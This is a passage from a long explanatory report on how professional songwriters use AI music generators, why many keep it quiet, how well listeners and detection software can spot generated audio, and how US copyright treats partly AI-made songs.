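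$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If one in five hitmakers uses a generator, each on a quarter of their songs, then $p$ is 0.05, and a song with five writers and producers has a 23 percent chance of involving a generator. If those hitmakers use it on every song, the chance is 67 percent. A hitmaker could then truthfully say that AI is in most sessions, even though four out of five colleagues never use it. These figures are again invented, and the generator may have made only a demo that nobody hears.

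The testimony of Christy, Rowe and the writers of "Say La V" establishes that some successful songwriters use generators for demos. Based on the surveys, a substantial minority of all professionals had probably at least tried one by the end of 2025, and the true share is probably higher than the reported one. It is still unclear whether most hitmakers use them. None of these surveys supports Shulman's "everybody" if it is taken literally.

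A list experiment wouldn't help much here, because there are too few hitmakers. If a hundred songs a year reach the top ten and each has five writers, there are at most 500 writers, and fewer if some write more than one hit. With 100 replies in each group, the range in the invented example would widen to between 5 and 55 percent. Matching songwriting credits to account histories donated by users would work better, even with small numbers, and Suno already has its own users' histories.

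## Why professionals keep quiet about AI

A professional who conceals AI use even in an anonymous survey presumably fears what would happen if people knew. The Decoder treats the criticism of the singer Teddy Swims, who had admitted to using AI, as a "cautionary tale", though his admission was fairly modest.

### What Teddy Swims said

In a keynote at the SXSW Sydney festival on 16 October 2025, Swims described three uses of AI, according to *Teddy Swims and Manager Luke Conway Speak Out on AI* (McNamara, 2025). He takes his own songs from four or five years ago, adds a prompt and hears them reimagined. He also uses AI to hear within seconds how new lyrics and a melody would sound as country, rock or pop, which could take months with musicians. Finally, his producer in Los Angeles can change a word in a finished song with an AI copy of Swims's voice, so Swims doesn't have to rent a studio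 and sing the line 15 times.

The first two uses resemble what Nashville writers do with demos. The third is the smallest, but it is the only one that necessarily leaves generated sound on a released record. Swims said listeners "wouldn't even tell the difference".

MusicRadar's *What we’ll do is maybe just take an acoustic* reports, however, that Swims wasn't "super pumped" about AI artists. He did like the chorus of an AI song that imitated his voice, and he asked to use it. The song's creator told him to seek the necessary rights, which Swims thought was "bullshit". His manager, Luke Conway, argued at the same event that streaming services should pay AI artists less than real ones.

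The Decoder, McNamara and MusicRadar don't name anyone who criticized Swims or mention a cancelled show, a lost contract or a drop in streams. The framing of the story did change, however. McNamara's headline has Swims and Conway speaking out on AI and artists' rights, while in MusicRadar's, Swims "admits" that he has used AI on his own material. *Teddy Swims Says He Uses AI to Make Music* (Alston, 2025) was still reporting the admission as news on 30 November, six weeks after the talk. Swims had volunteered the information on stage as advice to other musicians. A songwriter who followed the coverage could reasonably conclude that a remark about changing one word may lead to weeks of headlines about making music with AI.

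### Who can afford to be open

Timbaland has been far more open than Swims. *Sweet soulless music* (Pometsey) reports that he has made more than 50,000 songs on Suno, which he calls "Baby Timbo", and that he compares the tool to *Thriller*, the Michael Jackson album Quincy Jones produced. He also co-founded Stage Zero, an AI entertainment company whose first act is an artificial pop singer called TaTa. Michigan Public quotes him calling TaTa "a living, learning, autonomous music artist". He lost the goodwill of some colleagues, including Young Guru, by being so open, and people were still arguing about TaTa in October 2026, when *Is 2026 the fakest year in music?* (Gomez Sarmiento, 2026) reviewed the year's disputes about authenticity. But Timbaland has an AI company to promote, and controversy gives it useful publicity.

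Telisha Jones also gained from being open about using AI. Her AI singer, Xania Monet, topped two of Billboard's digital sales charts in the same week with "How Was I Supposed to Know", according to *AI Artists in the Music Industry*, and the resulting record deal with Hallwood Media was worth millions of dollars. The R&B singer Kehlani responded that nothing and no one on earth could justify AI to her. Jones, a poet, had no established singing career for such criticism to damage, and Monet was newsworthy in large part because of the AI.

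Established performers have more to lose. Tyga eventually talked about the AI on *$tarface* and said he knew people would be mad. Catlin (2026) reports in *So, Uh, One of the Songs of the Summer* that Tyga explained his earlier silence by comparing himself to a magician who doesn't reveal his tricks. This motive is different from fear. Musicians have always kept some methods to themselves, and a producer whose fee depends on an unusual sound would hardly want clients to know that a subscription can supply it.

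VICE's *7 Hip-Hop Artists Who Have Experimented With AI* calls 50 Cent perhaps the biggest defender of AI in rap, mostly because he uses it to mock his enemies. It also suggests that opponents of AI use the list to find artists they may want to stop listening to, a risk that a rapper as famous as 50 Cent can ignore.

Songwriters are in a different position, because few listeners know who wrote a song. The people who can punish them are singers, co-writers, publishers and labels. *SZA Slams Musicians Using AI* (Lochrie, 2026) reports that in June 2026 SZA attacked artists who use generators such as Suno. *SZA calls out AI music* (Laurent, 2026) quotes what she wrote to musicians who support the technology: "You're disgusting". Anyone hoping to write for her now has a good reason not to mention using Suno. Rolling Stone's explanation, fear of a public backlash, therefore fits singers better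 than songwriters. The public can mostly hurt songwriters indirectly, by making stars nervous about whom they work with.

Colleagues may be about as hostile to AI as the public. Inglis reports that in the Sonarworks survey of experienced engineers and producers, a fifth of respondents felt positive about AI in music technology, about 40 percent felt neutral, and about 40 percent felt negative. Inglis suspects that they disapprove mainly of services that generate whole songs, and a Suno user would be admitting to using one.

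### Denial and exposure in 2026

Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" is the best-documented case of denial in 2026. Listeners were suspicious even before its release on 5 June because a Los Angeles rapper was suddenly singing synth-pop in a British accent. When an interviewer asked on 2 June whether the song was AI, he said he could understand why people thought so and talked about the music his father used to play. Stereogum's *Fenix Flexin Denies Viral Song "Rubberz" Is AI-Generated* (2026) reports that he then denied it in an Instagram comment. On 20 June, illseed's *Is Fenix Flexin Using AI For "Rubberz" Hit?* (2026) reported that fans still couldn't decide.

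In late July, the producer Medasin posted videos arguing that Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" came from Treblo, a generator formerly known as Sonauto. He used it to reproduce the song's vocal style and pointed out that an audio snippet of the song had "Sonauto" in its filename. Fenix Flexin posted the song's stems as proof that he and his producer had made it. Medasin then showed how easily software can split any finished track into stems, and Fenix Flexin deleted his video. On 3 August, Treblo released a detector for its own output, which rated the song "Very likely Treblo" (Stereogum, *Treblo Appears To Confirm Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Is The First AI-Generated*, 2026). By 7 August, Fenix Flexin had conceded that AI was involved.

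He conceded little. Catlin quotes him as saying that he had never denied using AI, only said that "it had nun to do with the recording process", and that he hadn't known what the app was until the song was being mixed. Medasin believes the rapper layered his own voice over a fully generated track. The earlier denial and the later admission are both defensible because "AI-generated" has no agreed meaning, and artists can use that ambiguity to avoid an outright lie.

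Exposure doesn't seem to have ruined "Rubberz", which climbed to number 58 on the Hot 100, Billboard's main singles chart, while the evidence against it was accumulating. The argument may even have helped. Fenix Flexin got a lot of ridicule, including from Stereogum, which called the song "genuinely terrible". But nobody would have investigated a flop so thoroughly, so cases that become public are likely to involve songs that were already doing well. Fenix Flexin also performs his own material and doesn't depend on other artists to commission songs from him.

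Exposure did more harm to HAVEN., whose dance track "I Run" went viral in late 2025. Its uncredited vocal sounded so much like the British singer Jorja Smith that people speculated it was fake. According to Music Is To Blame's *Ayo Technology* (2026), the producers, Harrison Walker and Jacob Donaghue, later confirmed that they had used Suno to turn their own voices into a "soulful vocal sample", but denied trying to copy Smith. Streaming services took the original down, and the duo released a version with a human singer. The resemblance to Smith caused at least as much of the trouble as the silence about AI, so a generated drum part would probably have caused much less.

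### Do listeners punish disclosure?

Listeners' stated opinions of music made with AI are becoming more negative. The research company Luminate measured net interest, the share of people comfortable with such music minus the share uncomfortable, and found that it fell from -13 percent in May 2025 to -20 percent in November. About a third were indifferent, according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms*. If that share was exactly a third both times, the comfortable share fell from about 27 to 23 percent and the uncomfortable share rose from about 40 to 43 percent, a change that three or four people in every hundred would produce by switching from comfortable to uncomfortable.

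The decline was steepest among young people, and respondents were more negative about fully generated music than about partial uses such as AI lyrics or vocals. They most disliked new songs in the style of an existing artist. Luminate didn't ask why opinions had changed. Audrey Schomer, who wrote its report, suggests that musicians who campaign against AI may be influencing their fans, and that anxiety about jobs may also contribute. If she is right about the campaigns, a statement like SZA's makes disclosure riskier for everyone else.

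Survey answers about AI music in general don't show what people do when they like a particular song. Pometsey reports that "A Million Colors" had appeared in hundreds of thousands of TikTok videos, including a Kylie Jenner makeup tutorial, before listeners realized it came from Suno. Researchers can separate the effect of the AI label from that of the sound by playing everyone the same music and telling only some of them that an AI made it.

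In the first study of *AI composer bias* (2023), the psychologist Daniel Shank and four colleagues had people listen to excerpts of electronic and classical music, rate how much they liked each one and guess whether a human or an AI had composed it. People gave lower ratings to the excerpts they attributed to AI. This doesn't prove that the belief lowered the rating, because people may guess that music they dislike is by AI.

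In the second study, Shank's team therefore assigned the labels, telling listeners that either a human or an AI had composed the electronic music they heard. The label made no difference to how much they liked it. The team suspected this was because electronic music sounds artificial anyway, so they ran a third study with classical excerpts that sounded human. This time people liked the music less when they believed an AI had composed it.

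The penalty is therefore real in some settings, but it did not appear in one of the two experiments that tested it directly. If the researchers' explanation is right, a dance producer could lose little by disclosing AI use, while a country singer, whose audience expects a human voice and a true story, would lose more. None of the listeners were given a label such as "a human wrote this song and an AI played the guitar on the demo", which is closer to what most professionals would have to disclose. They also judged excerpts by strangers, whereas fans of a known artist such as Teddy Swims might forgive him more easily or feel more betrayed.

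Professionals also have to consider whether an admission would make people doubt their other work. *The transparency dilemma*, a 2025 paper by the management researchers Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, reports 13 experiments on AI and trust. Participants judged people such as professors, analysts and creative workers, and consistently had less trust in those who disclosed using AI than in those who said nothing. It made no difference whether the disclosure was voluntary or required. Because participants lost trust in the person, their doubts could easily spread to songs made without AI, although the experiments didn't test this with a musician's catalog. In the last experiment, trust fell even further when somebody else exposed the AI use.

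### One songwriter's choice

Those two results, a cost for telling and a larger cost for exposure, are enough to work out when silence pays. Let $T$ be what a songwriter loses by telling, $E$ what exposure would cost, and $q$ the probability of exposure. Silence is cheaper on average when

$$qE < T$$

In an example with invented numbers, a songwriter saves $5,000 a year by making demos and backing parts with an AI generator. Telling people would cost the songwriter $10,000 in lost commissions. Being found out would cost $60,000, because a star would drop a planned single and two regular co-writers would stop calling. The chance of being found out is 5 percent a year.

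| What the songwriter does | Result if nobody finds out | Result if somebody exposes it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't use a generator | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Uses one and tells people | -$5,000 | -$5,000 | -$5,000 |
| Uses one and keeps quiet | +$5,000 | -$55,000 | +$2,000 |

With these numbers, silent use is the best choice on average and open use is the worst. Silence beats telling if the chance of exposure is below one in six, and it beats giving up the generator if the chance is below one in twelve. Between those two values, giving up the generator is the best choice. Open use is never best, because the penalty for telling is larger than the savings. When exposure is unlikely, critics who punish every admission mainly discourage songwriters from admitting AI use, though they may hope to discourage the use itself.

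The result changes if the songwriter thinks further ahead. The risk of exposure accumulates, and at 5 percent a year the chance of being found out at least once in four years is

$$1 - 0.95^4 \approx 0.185$$

The average cost of exposure over those years is then about $11,100, more than a single $10,000 penalty for telling at the start. But this assumes that people forgive the songwriter after a year. If the lost commissions recur every year, silence remains cheaper. Because an admission can't be taken back, a songwriter may also prefer to wait and tell people later if attitudes soften.

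The three quantities depend on how AI is used. A re-recorded demo is hard to expose, and admitting to it does fairly little harm because the public still hears a human performance. A generated sample is easier for somebody like Medasin to find, and admitting to it raises harder questions about who made the music and who owns it. This may explain why Christy, Reaves and Nichols all spoke about demos, while most of what is known about retro samples comes from people describing what others do.

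An artist may also worry about being put in the wrong category. Conway wants lower royalties for AI artists, and presumably doesn't count Swims as one. But if a streaming service had a single checkbox for AI use, a singer who used AI to replace one word and a person who generated an entire album might both have to tick it. Uncertainty over copyright is another reason to say nothing.

### Why an honest denial is worth so little

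Musicians who don't use AI can break the silence by saying so, as Luke Bryan tried to do. News Times' *Luke Bryan Denies Using AI To Write ‘Fish Hunt Golf Drink’* (2026) reports that on 3 June 2026 the country star told a television station that accusations of using AI on the single were "completely false". Fenix Flexin denied the accusations against "Rubberz" within about a week of Bryan's statement. Bryan's denial may be entirely true, but listeners could not tell from the words alone which of the two to believe.

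Suppose that a share $g$ of songs contains generated audio, that everyone who made the other songs truthfully calls them AI-free, and that a share $d$ of the AI users makes the same claim. The share of these claims that are true is

$$\frac{1-g}{(1-g)+gd}$$

If 30 percent of songs contain generated audio and nine in ten of their makers deny it, 72 percent of the denials are true. A listener who knew only the 30 percent figure would already give a song a 70 percent chance of being AI-free, so a denial adds almost no information. If only one in five AI users lied, 92 percent of the denials would be true, and an honest musician would gain something by denying AI use.

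This would change if songwriters could prove they worked without AI. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each analysed markets in which sellers can prove how good their product is. The best sellers provide proof, which makes buyers suspicious of everyone else. The next best then have to provide it too, and eventually buyers take silence as a sign of a poor product. In music, silence is still ambiguous. A songwriter may say nothing because they used a generator, because they dislike interviews, or because nobody asked.

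The usual forms of proof are also becoming less convincing, as Fenix Flexin's stems showed. Dated project files and video of the recording session would be stronger evidence, but few musicians want to document every working day in case someone accuses them. A video can also show a real performance of a melody that came from a generator.

### "Only if asked"

Sonarworks' finding that only 6 percent of respondents would conceal their AI use may be compatible with Rolling Stone's account of an industry that hides it. Inglis reports that the large majority who favored openness chose either full transparency or "situational disclosure", which means acknowledging AI use if asked. He doesn't give the split between them.

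"Don't ask, don't tell" describes a situation in which many people would disclose their AI use only if asked, and nobody asks. In a hypothetical group of 100 professionals who use AI, 6 would conceal it, 45 would disclose it if asked, and 49 would always volunteer it. If only one in ten of the 45 is ever asked, about 46 of the 100 stay silent, although 94 believe in some form of disclosure. The survey and Rolling Stone's report could therefore both be accurate.

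The survey probably overstates how open professionals would be about using generators. Its most popular tools were for audio restoration, and it is easy to admit using software to remove hiss from a vocal. People also don't always answer the way they expect to. When Fenix Flexin was asked directly before his song came out, he talked instead about his father's taste in music.

Under this norm, a label that would rather not know whether an artist used AI can easily avoid finding out by not asking. Labels reportedly rely on an "honor system," which works only if someone asks or the artist feels obliged to disclose AI use unprompted.

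### More openness in late 2026

Tyga, Fenix Flexin and several other artists talked about AI in the summer of 2026. Joe Nichols described the Suno demo behind "Say La V" without being pressured, although Saving Country Music reports that the interview left some people worried about how far AI had spread into country songwriting. Luke Steele, of the Australian band Empire of the Sun, said that many studio tools now include AI. Stereogum reports that Charli XCX's "No One Lasts Forever" uses an AI-powered plug-in called Concatenator, and treats this as far less serious than generating a song and lying about it.

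These examples don't establish a trend. Nobody appears to have surveyed the same musicians about disclosure over time, and artists who say nothing don't make the news. Admissions could also be increasing because more musicians use AI, even if the same small fraction of users admit it. Suno's deals with labels may have made its product more respectable, but that same summer Bryan went on television to deny an accusation of AI use.

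Professionals seem increasingly willing to say they used AI, as long as they can add that it didn't do the part they are known for. A producer from the Bronx who has made beats for Drake told Complex that an AI voice is acceptable but that generating a whole song is "not fair". Nichols and Tyga both emphasized what humans had contributed. Even Fenix Flexin, after months of accusations, admitted to using a tool but not to generating the song.

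## Whether listeners or software can detect hidden AI use

A songwriter benefits from hiding AI use only if exposure is unlikely, which depends partly on whether other people can detect it in the finished recording. They can listen for signs of AI or use a detector, software that estimates whether audio came from a music generator.

### What listeners can hear

In the summer of 2025, Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues played people pairs of songs for *Echoes of Humanity* (2025). One song in each pair came from a Suno user on Reddit, and the other from an independent artist in a collection that predates Suno. Listeners could answer that the first song, the second, both or neither was AI, or that they couldn't tell. Everyone judged two random pairs and two pairs of similar-sounding songs, then a trap that paired the opening of Beethoven's Fifth with a song that opens with a statement that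 it isn't human. The researchers kept only the 308 people who recognized the Beethoven, passed the trap and hadn't heard any of the other songs before.

Listeners picked the Suno song 53 percent of the time in the random pairs, which is no better than guessing, and 66 percent of the time in the similar pairs. These percentages leave out answers of "both", "neither" or "can't tell", although exactly one song in each pair was AI-generated. If those answers count as wrong, listeners were right 34 percent of the time overall.

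Listeners did better on similar pairs than on random ones, but the difference no longer met the usual 5 percent standard of significance when the researchers allowed for some pairs being harder than others. The test used at most 15 Suno songs, five in the random pairs and ten in the similar ones, and those ten may have been more obvious. If the difference is real, it is probably because someone comparing a metal song with a pop song has too many other differences to think about.

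Experience made a clearer difference. More than ten years of playing an instrument multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 3.5, and knowing about AI music services multiplied them by about 2.4. Professionals should therefore do better than the public, though Metro Boomin mistook "BBL Drizzy" for a human recording. The Suno songs date from July 2023 to February 2025, so even the newest is 18 months older than v6.

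Results also depend heavily on the generator. *SONICS* (2024), which introduced a large collection of human and AI-generated songs, includes a listening test with 25-second clips. Listeners recognized 82 percent of the songs from Suno v3.5 as AI-generated, but only 23 percent of those from Udio 32, a model that made 32-second clips. Both models are now long out of date.

The most quoted figure is less informative than either test. *Humans can no longer tell AI music from the real thing* (Oman Observer, 2025) reports that the polling firm Ipsos played two AI clips and one human clip to 9,000 people for the streaming service Deezer between 6 and 10 October 2025. Deezer announced that 97 percent couldn't tell the difference, but O'Brien pointed out in The Verge that this included anyone who misjudged even one of the three clips.

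Someone guessing at random would get all three clips right one time in eight, so 12.5 percent of people should have passed by luck, but only 3 percent did. Either many people declined to guess or these clips were misleading. TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025) reports that all three were rock and that the human one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy, but it doesn't name the generator. Three clips can't show how well people recognize AI music in general, and the 97 percent who failed weren't necessarily fooled by every clip.

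All these tests used songs whose whole audio came from a generator. None asked listeners to find one generated part in a human recording.

### How detectors work

Software can find traces that are too faint to hear. To turn a short sequence of codes into tens of thousands of measurements a second, a generator's decoder usually works in stages, each of which multiplies the number of values. Dugelay, Barand and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection*, explain that the usual operation for this adds small peaks to the spectrum, the breakdown of a sound into its frequencies. If a stage receives $f_s$ values a second and produces $k$ times as many, the peaks appear at

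$$f = m f_s, \qquad m = 0, 1, \dots, \lfloor k/2 \rfloor$$

A stage that turns 6,000 values a second into 48,000, for example, has $k=8$ and leaves peaks at 0, 6,000, 12,000, 18,000 and 24,000 hertz. Several stages produce a more complicated pattern. The pattern depends on the decoder's design, not on the music it was trained on, so a country ballad and a techno track from the same generator share it.

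Researchers at Deezer published a simple detector based on this in 2025. It averages the spectrum over time, which blurs the notes together but leaves the fixed peaks in place. It then subtracts the smooth background and passes the rest to a classifier, a program that has learned from labeled examples which peaks indicate a generator. Other detectors are neural networks that learn which features to use from images of the spectrum, which makes their decisions harder to explain.

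Both kinds of detector are nearly perfect on clean tracks from a generator they were trained on. Dugelay and colleagues, some of whom work at Deezer, trained a detector on Suno v5 tracks, and it had an F1 score of 0.998 on other v5 tracks. F1 combines the share of generated tracks a detector finds with the share of its flags that are right, and a perfect score is 1.

*MUSEBENCH* (Liu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026), the broadest comparison, tested 11 detectors on human music and the output of ten generators. Five scored between 99.5 and 99.8 percent in balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on human and on generated tracks. Two commercial products did much worse. Ircam Amplify missed 29 percent of the generated tracks, and Resemble AI, better known for detecting fake speech, wrongly flagged 71 percent of the human ones. The comparison isn't quite fair to these two, because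 the other nine had trained on tracks from the same collection as the test tracks.

### New generators, edited audio and old records

A detector trained on one version of Suno may not detect songs from the next. Dugelay and colleagues ran an older detector that scored 0.965 on Suno v3.5 but 0.360 on v5. Liu and colleagues got more encouraging results. When they left one generator at a time out of the training, their best detectors often stayed above 95 percent. They suggest this may be partly because some of the generators were trained on the same music.

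The effect also appears outside the laboratory. In *Assessing AI-generated music detection in real-world broadcast monitoring*, López-Ayala, Garcia de la Cruz and colleagues (2026) applied five detectors for Suno v3.5 to commercial tracks released from 2021 to 2026. Among the artists with the most flagged tracks, scores rose after that version came out in 2024 and later fell, presumably because musicians had switched to newer models. The drop could be mistaken for a decline in the use of AI.

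Ordinary studio processing can also hide or move the traces. According to Dugelay and colleagues, *The AI Music Arms Race* (2025), a study of 30,000 full tracks, found that simple changes to the audio made every system it tested unreliable. In their own experiment, one common edit cut the score of Deezer's 2025 method on Suno v5 from 0.998 to 0.008. Their redesigned detector scored 0.986 after the same edit but only 0.279 after a different one, although a new decision threshold might recover some of the loss.

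Detectors can also mistake human music for AI music. Liu and colleagues ran detectors on 8,672 human recordings uploaded before 2010, from a source the detectors hadn't trained on. For a separate test, they made AI remixes by running human tracks through a generator with musicians' suggestions as prompts.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy on familiar music | Unfamiliar human tracks wrongly flagged | AI remixes missed |
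|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18+Spec | Over 99% | Over 40% | 0% |
| AST | Over 99% | 20.2% | 4.8% |
| M5 | 94.3% | 24.2% | 20.1% |
| Deezer's 2025 method | 97.6% | 5.6% | 36.8% |

The detector that caught every remix also flagged more than 40 percent of the old human recordings, and the detector with the fewest false alarms missed the most remixes. A near-perfect score on familiar music is therefore weak evidence of how accurately a detector will classify an unfamiliar musician's recordings.

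Edited human recordings are especially easy to mistake for AI. *Distinguishing AI-Generated Music from Edited Audio as a Hard-Negative Robustness Task* (Moroşanu, Cecan and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector trained on YouTube uploads to separate AI versions of songs from remixes and other human edits. The detector reached a balanced accuracy of 81 percent on a test of only 97 videos.

### From a generated song to a re-recorded demo

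Detectors work best on fully generated tracks that nobody has altered much. A company has an advantage in detecting its own generator's output because it knows the decoder and can produce unlimited examples. The Treblo detector that flagged "Rubberz" is an in-house detector of this kind.

A generated vocal over human instruments is much harder to detect. Rigaud, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues believe their July 2026 paper, *Detection of AI-generated stems within hybrid human-AI music*, is the first study of such mixtures. They took 150 songs and passed either the vocal or the backing through a codec, which leaves traces like a generator's. An ordinary detector flagged 55 percent of the songs with a processed vocal at its normal volume, and 12 percent when the vocal was 12 decibels quieter. It flagged at least 97 percent of the songs with a processed backing at every volume, but it labeled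 the entire track as generated, including the real singer.

Splitting a song into stems and testing each one doesn't reliably show which parts are AI-generated, because the separation software spreads the traces of AI across all the stems. When only the backing was AI-generated, this procedure flagged the real vocal as AI 95 percent of the time. Rigaud and colleagues got better results by using the stems only to estimate how loud each part was at each moment, then checking whether the traces in the full mix appeared when a given part was prominent.

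*A Stem-Agnostic Approach to Hybrid AI Music Detection* (Namballa, Rigaud and Hennequin, September 2026) extended the idea to other instruments. Its system worked well on vocals and drums but did no better than chance on bass, because separating the bass from the mix discards most of the higher frequencies where its traces would be visible. *How Much AI Is in This Track?* (2026) tries to estimate what proportion of the sound is artificial. It found that a detector with over 99 percent accuracy on pure tracks gives only a noisy indication on mixed ones. No public collection of mixed songs made with commercial generators exists, so all three papers imitate generated parts with a codec. Their results could therefore be worse on real releases.

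Software probably can't detect a single word replaced using AI, like those in Teddy Swims's songs. When Rigaud and colleagues trained a detector on one-second excerpts, it wrongly flagged 2 percent of the human ones as AI. At that rate, a three-minute song made entirely by humans would produce three or four false alarms across its 180 seconds, so one correct detection would be hard to tell apart from the errors.

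None of these studies tested a chopped retro sample, which combines most of the difficulties. If a generated loop supplies nearly all the music behind a rapper, it resembles the artificial backing tracks that were easy to flag. If a producer keeps only a few organ chords and puts them under new drums, the detector gets short, edited fragments partly covered by other sounds.

The nearest tested equivalent is television, where programs play short pieces of music under speech. López-Ayala and colleagues collected 40 hours of real broadcasts, half with Suno v3.5 tracks that all five of their detectors had recognized in clean form. A detector that scored 0.992 on clean music scored 0.186 on the broadcasts, and one trained on mixtures of music and speech scored 0.472. The test used the low-quality recordings that monitoring companies store, which made detection harder than it would be in a streamed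 rap song. Still, a detector couldn't settle whether Young Guru's "more than half" is right, particularly since human producers edit real soul records in the same ways and could set off false alarms.

If musicians re-record an AI demo from scratch, as Joe Nichols seems to have done with "Say La V", the new recording contains no generated audio for a detector to find. Some evidence could survive in the composition. *Double Entendre* (2025) looks for signs of AI-written lyrics in a recording, but most Nashville writers supply their own words. Liu and colleagues noticed abrupt chord changes in generated rock songs, as well as piano parts with more than ten notes at once. A human band would have to fix the piano parts and would probably choose to fix the chord changes.

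### How many accusations would be wrong

Suppose that 1,000 songs include 100 with generated audio. A detector finds 90 percent of these and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. It therefore flags 90 songs correctly and 45 of the 900 human songs by mistake, so 45 of its 135 accusations, or one in three, are wrong. In general, if $g$ is the share of songs with generated audio, $h$ the hit rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of wrong accusations is

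$$\frac{f(1-g)}{f(1-g)+hg}$$

| Songs with generated audio, out of 1,000 | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of accusations that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 5% | 90 | 45 | 33% |
| 100 | 90% | 1% | 90 | 9 | 9% |
| 100 | 90% | 20% | 90 | 180 | 67% |
| 100 | 50% | 5% | 50 | 45 | 47% |
| 500 | 90% | 5% | 450 | 25 | 5% |

The inputs are invented, but the 5 percent false-alarm rate is close to that of Deezer's 2025 method on unfamiliar human music, and the 20 percent rate is close to AST's. The 50 percent hit rate is roughly that of an ordinary detector on artificial vocals at normal volume. In the last row, the same detector's flags are far more reliable because half of the songs are generated. A streaming service that screens many AI uploads can therefore get good results from a detector that would be unfair to use on established songwriters.

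Dugelay and colleagues warn that a false accusation can irreparably harm a musician's finances and reputation. They recommend that people review the results and treat a detector's score as one piece of evidence. For a hit suspected of hidden AI use, reviewers could also check the project files or an earlier demo.

### What Deezer finds in new uploads

Deezer publishes the most detailed figures on uploads. In October 2026, the company announced that it receives nearly 90,000 fully generated tracks a day, more than half of all new music on peak days (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*). The share was 10 percent in January 2025 and 34 percent that November. Paste's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated* reported that it reached half in July 2026. López-Ayala and colleagues note that BMAT, which monitors music on television, also reports a growing amount of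 AI music in broadcasts.

Fully AI-generated tracks account for 1 to 3 percent of streams on Deezer. The company considers up to 85 percent of those streams in 2025 fraudulent, meaning that somebody faked the plays to collect royalties. If that rate still holds, genuine listening to these tracks could be as little as 0.15 to 0.45 percent of all streams on the service.

Deezer's figures provide almost no information about hitmakers. Ninety thousand tracks a day is nearly 33 million a year, so the total would barely change even if all of a year's top-ten hits came straight from Suno. The figures are also for fully generated tracks, whereas a professional is more likely to use a generator for a demo, a sample or one part.

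Deezer's November announcement, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026), reports that 74 percent of streaming users think they have no fully generated music in their playlists. Yet nearly 57 percent of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October already had at least one such track. These are different groups of people, and a single track was enough to be counted in the second. Rare false alarms could also inflate the 57 percent figure. At a false-alarm rate of 0.084 percent, a library of 1,000 human-made songs would have a 57 percent chance of at least one wrong flag.

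Deezer's actual rate of flagging human-made tracks may be far lower than that. RTL's *90.000 chansons générées par IA chaque jour* (2026) reports Deezer's claim to filter 99.9 percent of AI-created music, but that figure doesn't measure how many human-made tracks it flags.

### What the labels could use

The Decoder's claim that the major labels lack reliable detection software was doubtful for fully generated tracks even in March 2026, and is hard to reconcile with later evidence. Deezer had announced in January that it was moving to sell its detector, and by October it was licensing the technology to the wider music industry. Liu and colleagues list other commercial systems, including one from the distributor Believe and one from Audible Magic, which identifies recordings. A label could have bought a tool that would usually identify correctly whether a new act's songs came straight from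 Suno, as long as the tool was updated for new versions of the generator.

The claim was essentially correct for the hidden use that Rolling Stone described. Rigaud and colleagues knew of no published method for finding generated parts in a human mix before their own, which appeared four months after the article. The methods available since then are research prototypes that nobody has tested on a public set of real commercial releases. In its October announcement, Deezer promised to detect fully generated music but didn't offer to identify a generated vocal or sample. It also didn't name any major label as a customer, so it is unclear whether Universal, Sony or Warner uses the tool.

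Unlike streaming services, labels can ask a producer for the original stems. A detector could then examine the vocal by itself, without other instruments covering the traces of AI. A producer could fake the stems by splitting a finished AI song, which Medasin showed was easy, but this might not help much, since Rigaud and colleagues found that the traces carry over into every separated stem. A vocal stem could still contain one generated line among forty real ones, though, and Namballa and colleagues say their system can't yet handle stems that are part human and part AI.

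## What copyright law does to a song made partly with AI

Generated parts affect who owns a song even if nobody detects them. American copyright protects only what a human created, so a songwriter who uses a generator may own less of a song than the contract states. The generator may also have copied someone else's music, in training or in its output.

### Only people can be authors

Copyright requires a human author. In 1884 the Supreme Court let a photographer own the copyright in a portrait because it expressed his own conception, even though a camera had made it. More recently, a federal appeals court held that a monkey can't register a copyright in the photographs it takes. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023) cites both cases and applies the same rule to AI. If someone supplies only a prompt and the generator determines the music, the Office won't register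 the result because it has no human author. A guitarist using an effects pedal still decides what to play, so the pedal doesn't cause this problem.

The leading court case on AI is about an image that Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register in 2018. He described it as the autonomous work of an algorithm. The Copyright Office refused, a federal court upheld the refusal in 2023, and an appeals court agreed in March 2025. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026, so the ruling stands. But Thaler claimed no creative contribution to the image, so his case doesn't settle how much a human has to add.

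The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025) concludes that, with current technology, prompts alone aren't enough for copyright protection, however detailed they are. It cites a statement in Udio's user guide that the same text describes an infinite number of possible tracks. The Office compares revising a prompt, even a hundred times, to re-rolling the dice, and says that hard work doesn't earn a copyright. Universal had made a similar argument to the Office, comparing the user to someone who asks a musician friend for a love song and then claims to have co-written it.

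Material a person made keeps its protection when it goes through a generator, as long as people can still perceive it in the result. The Copyright Office registered an AI image that an artist had made from her hand drawing of a mask with roses, because the lines of the drawing were still visible, but the registration covers only those human elements. It refused to register a photograph that an app had repainted in the style of van Gogh, in which the applicant's own work was no longer clearly visible. A songwriter who uploads a tune sung over a guitar likewise keeps protection for the tune if listeners can still hear it in the result.

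Copyright can also protect creative editing and arranging, so a producer who substantially rebuilds a generated track in Suno Studio may own the changes. The Office said it might reach a different conclusion about prompts if users gained more control. The MIDI input and line-by-line editing that Suno added in 2026 give users more control. Courts can also disagree with the Office.

The Beijing Internet Court decided in 2023 that a man was the author of a picture he had made with the image generator Stable Diffusion, and owned its copyright, because his more than 150 prompts and later adjustments reflected his personal expression. The decision doesn't bind other Chinese courts. Under its reasoning, though, a songwriter who spent an evening refining prompts might own the copyright to the resulting melody in China but not in the United States.

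### One song, part by part

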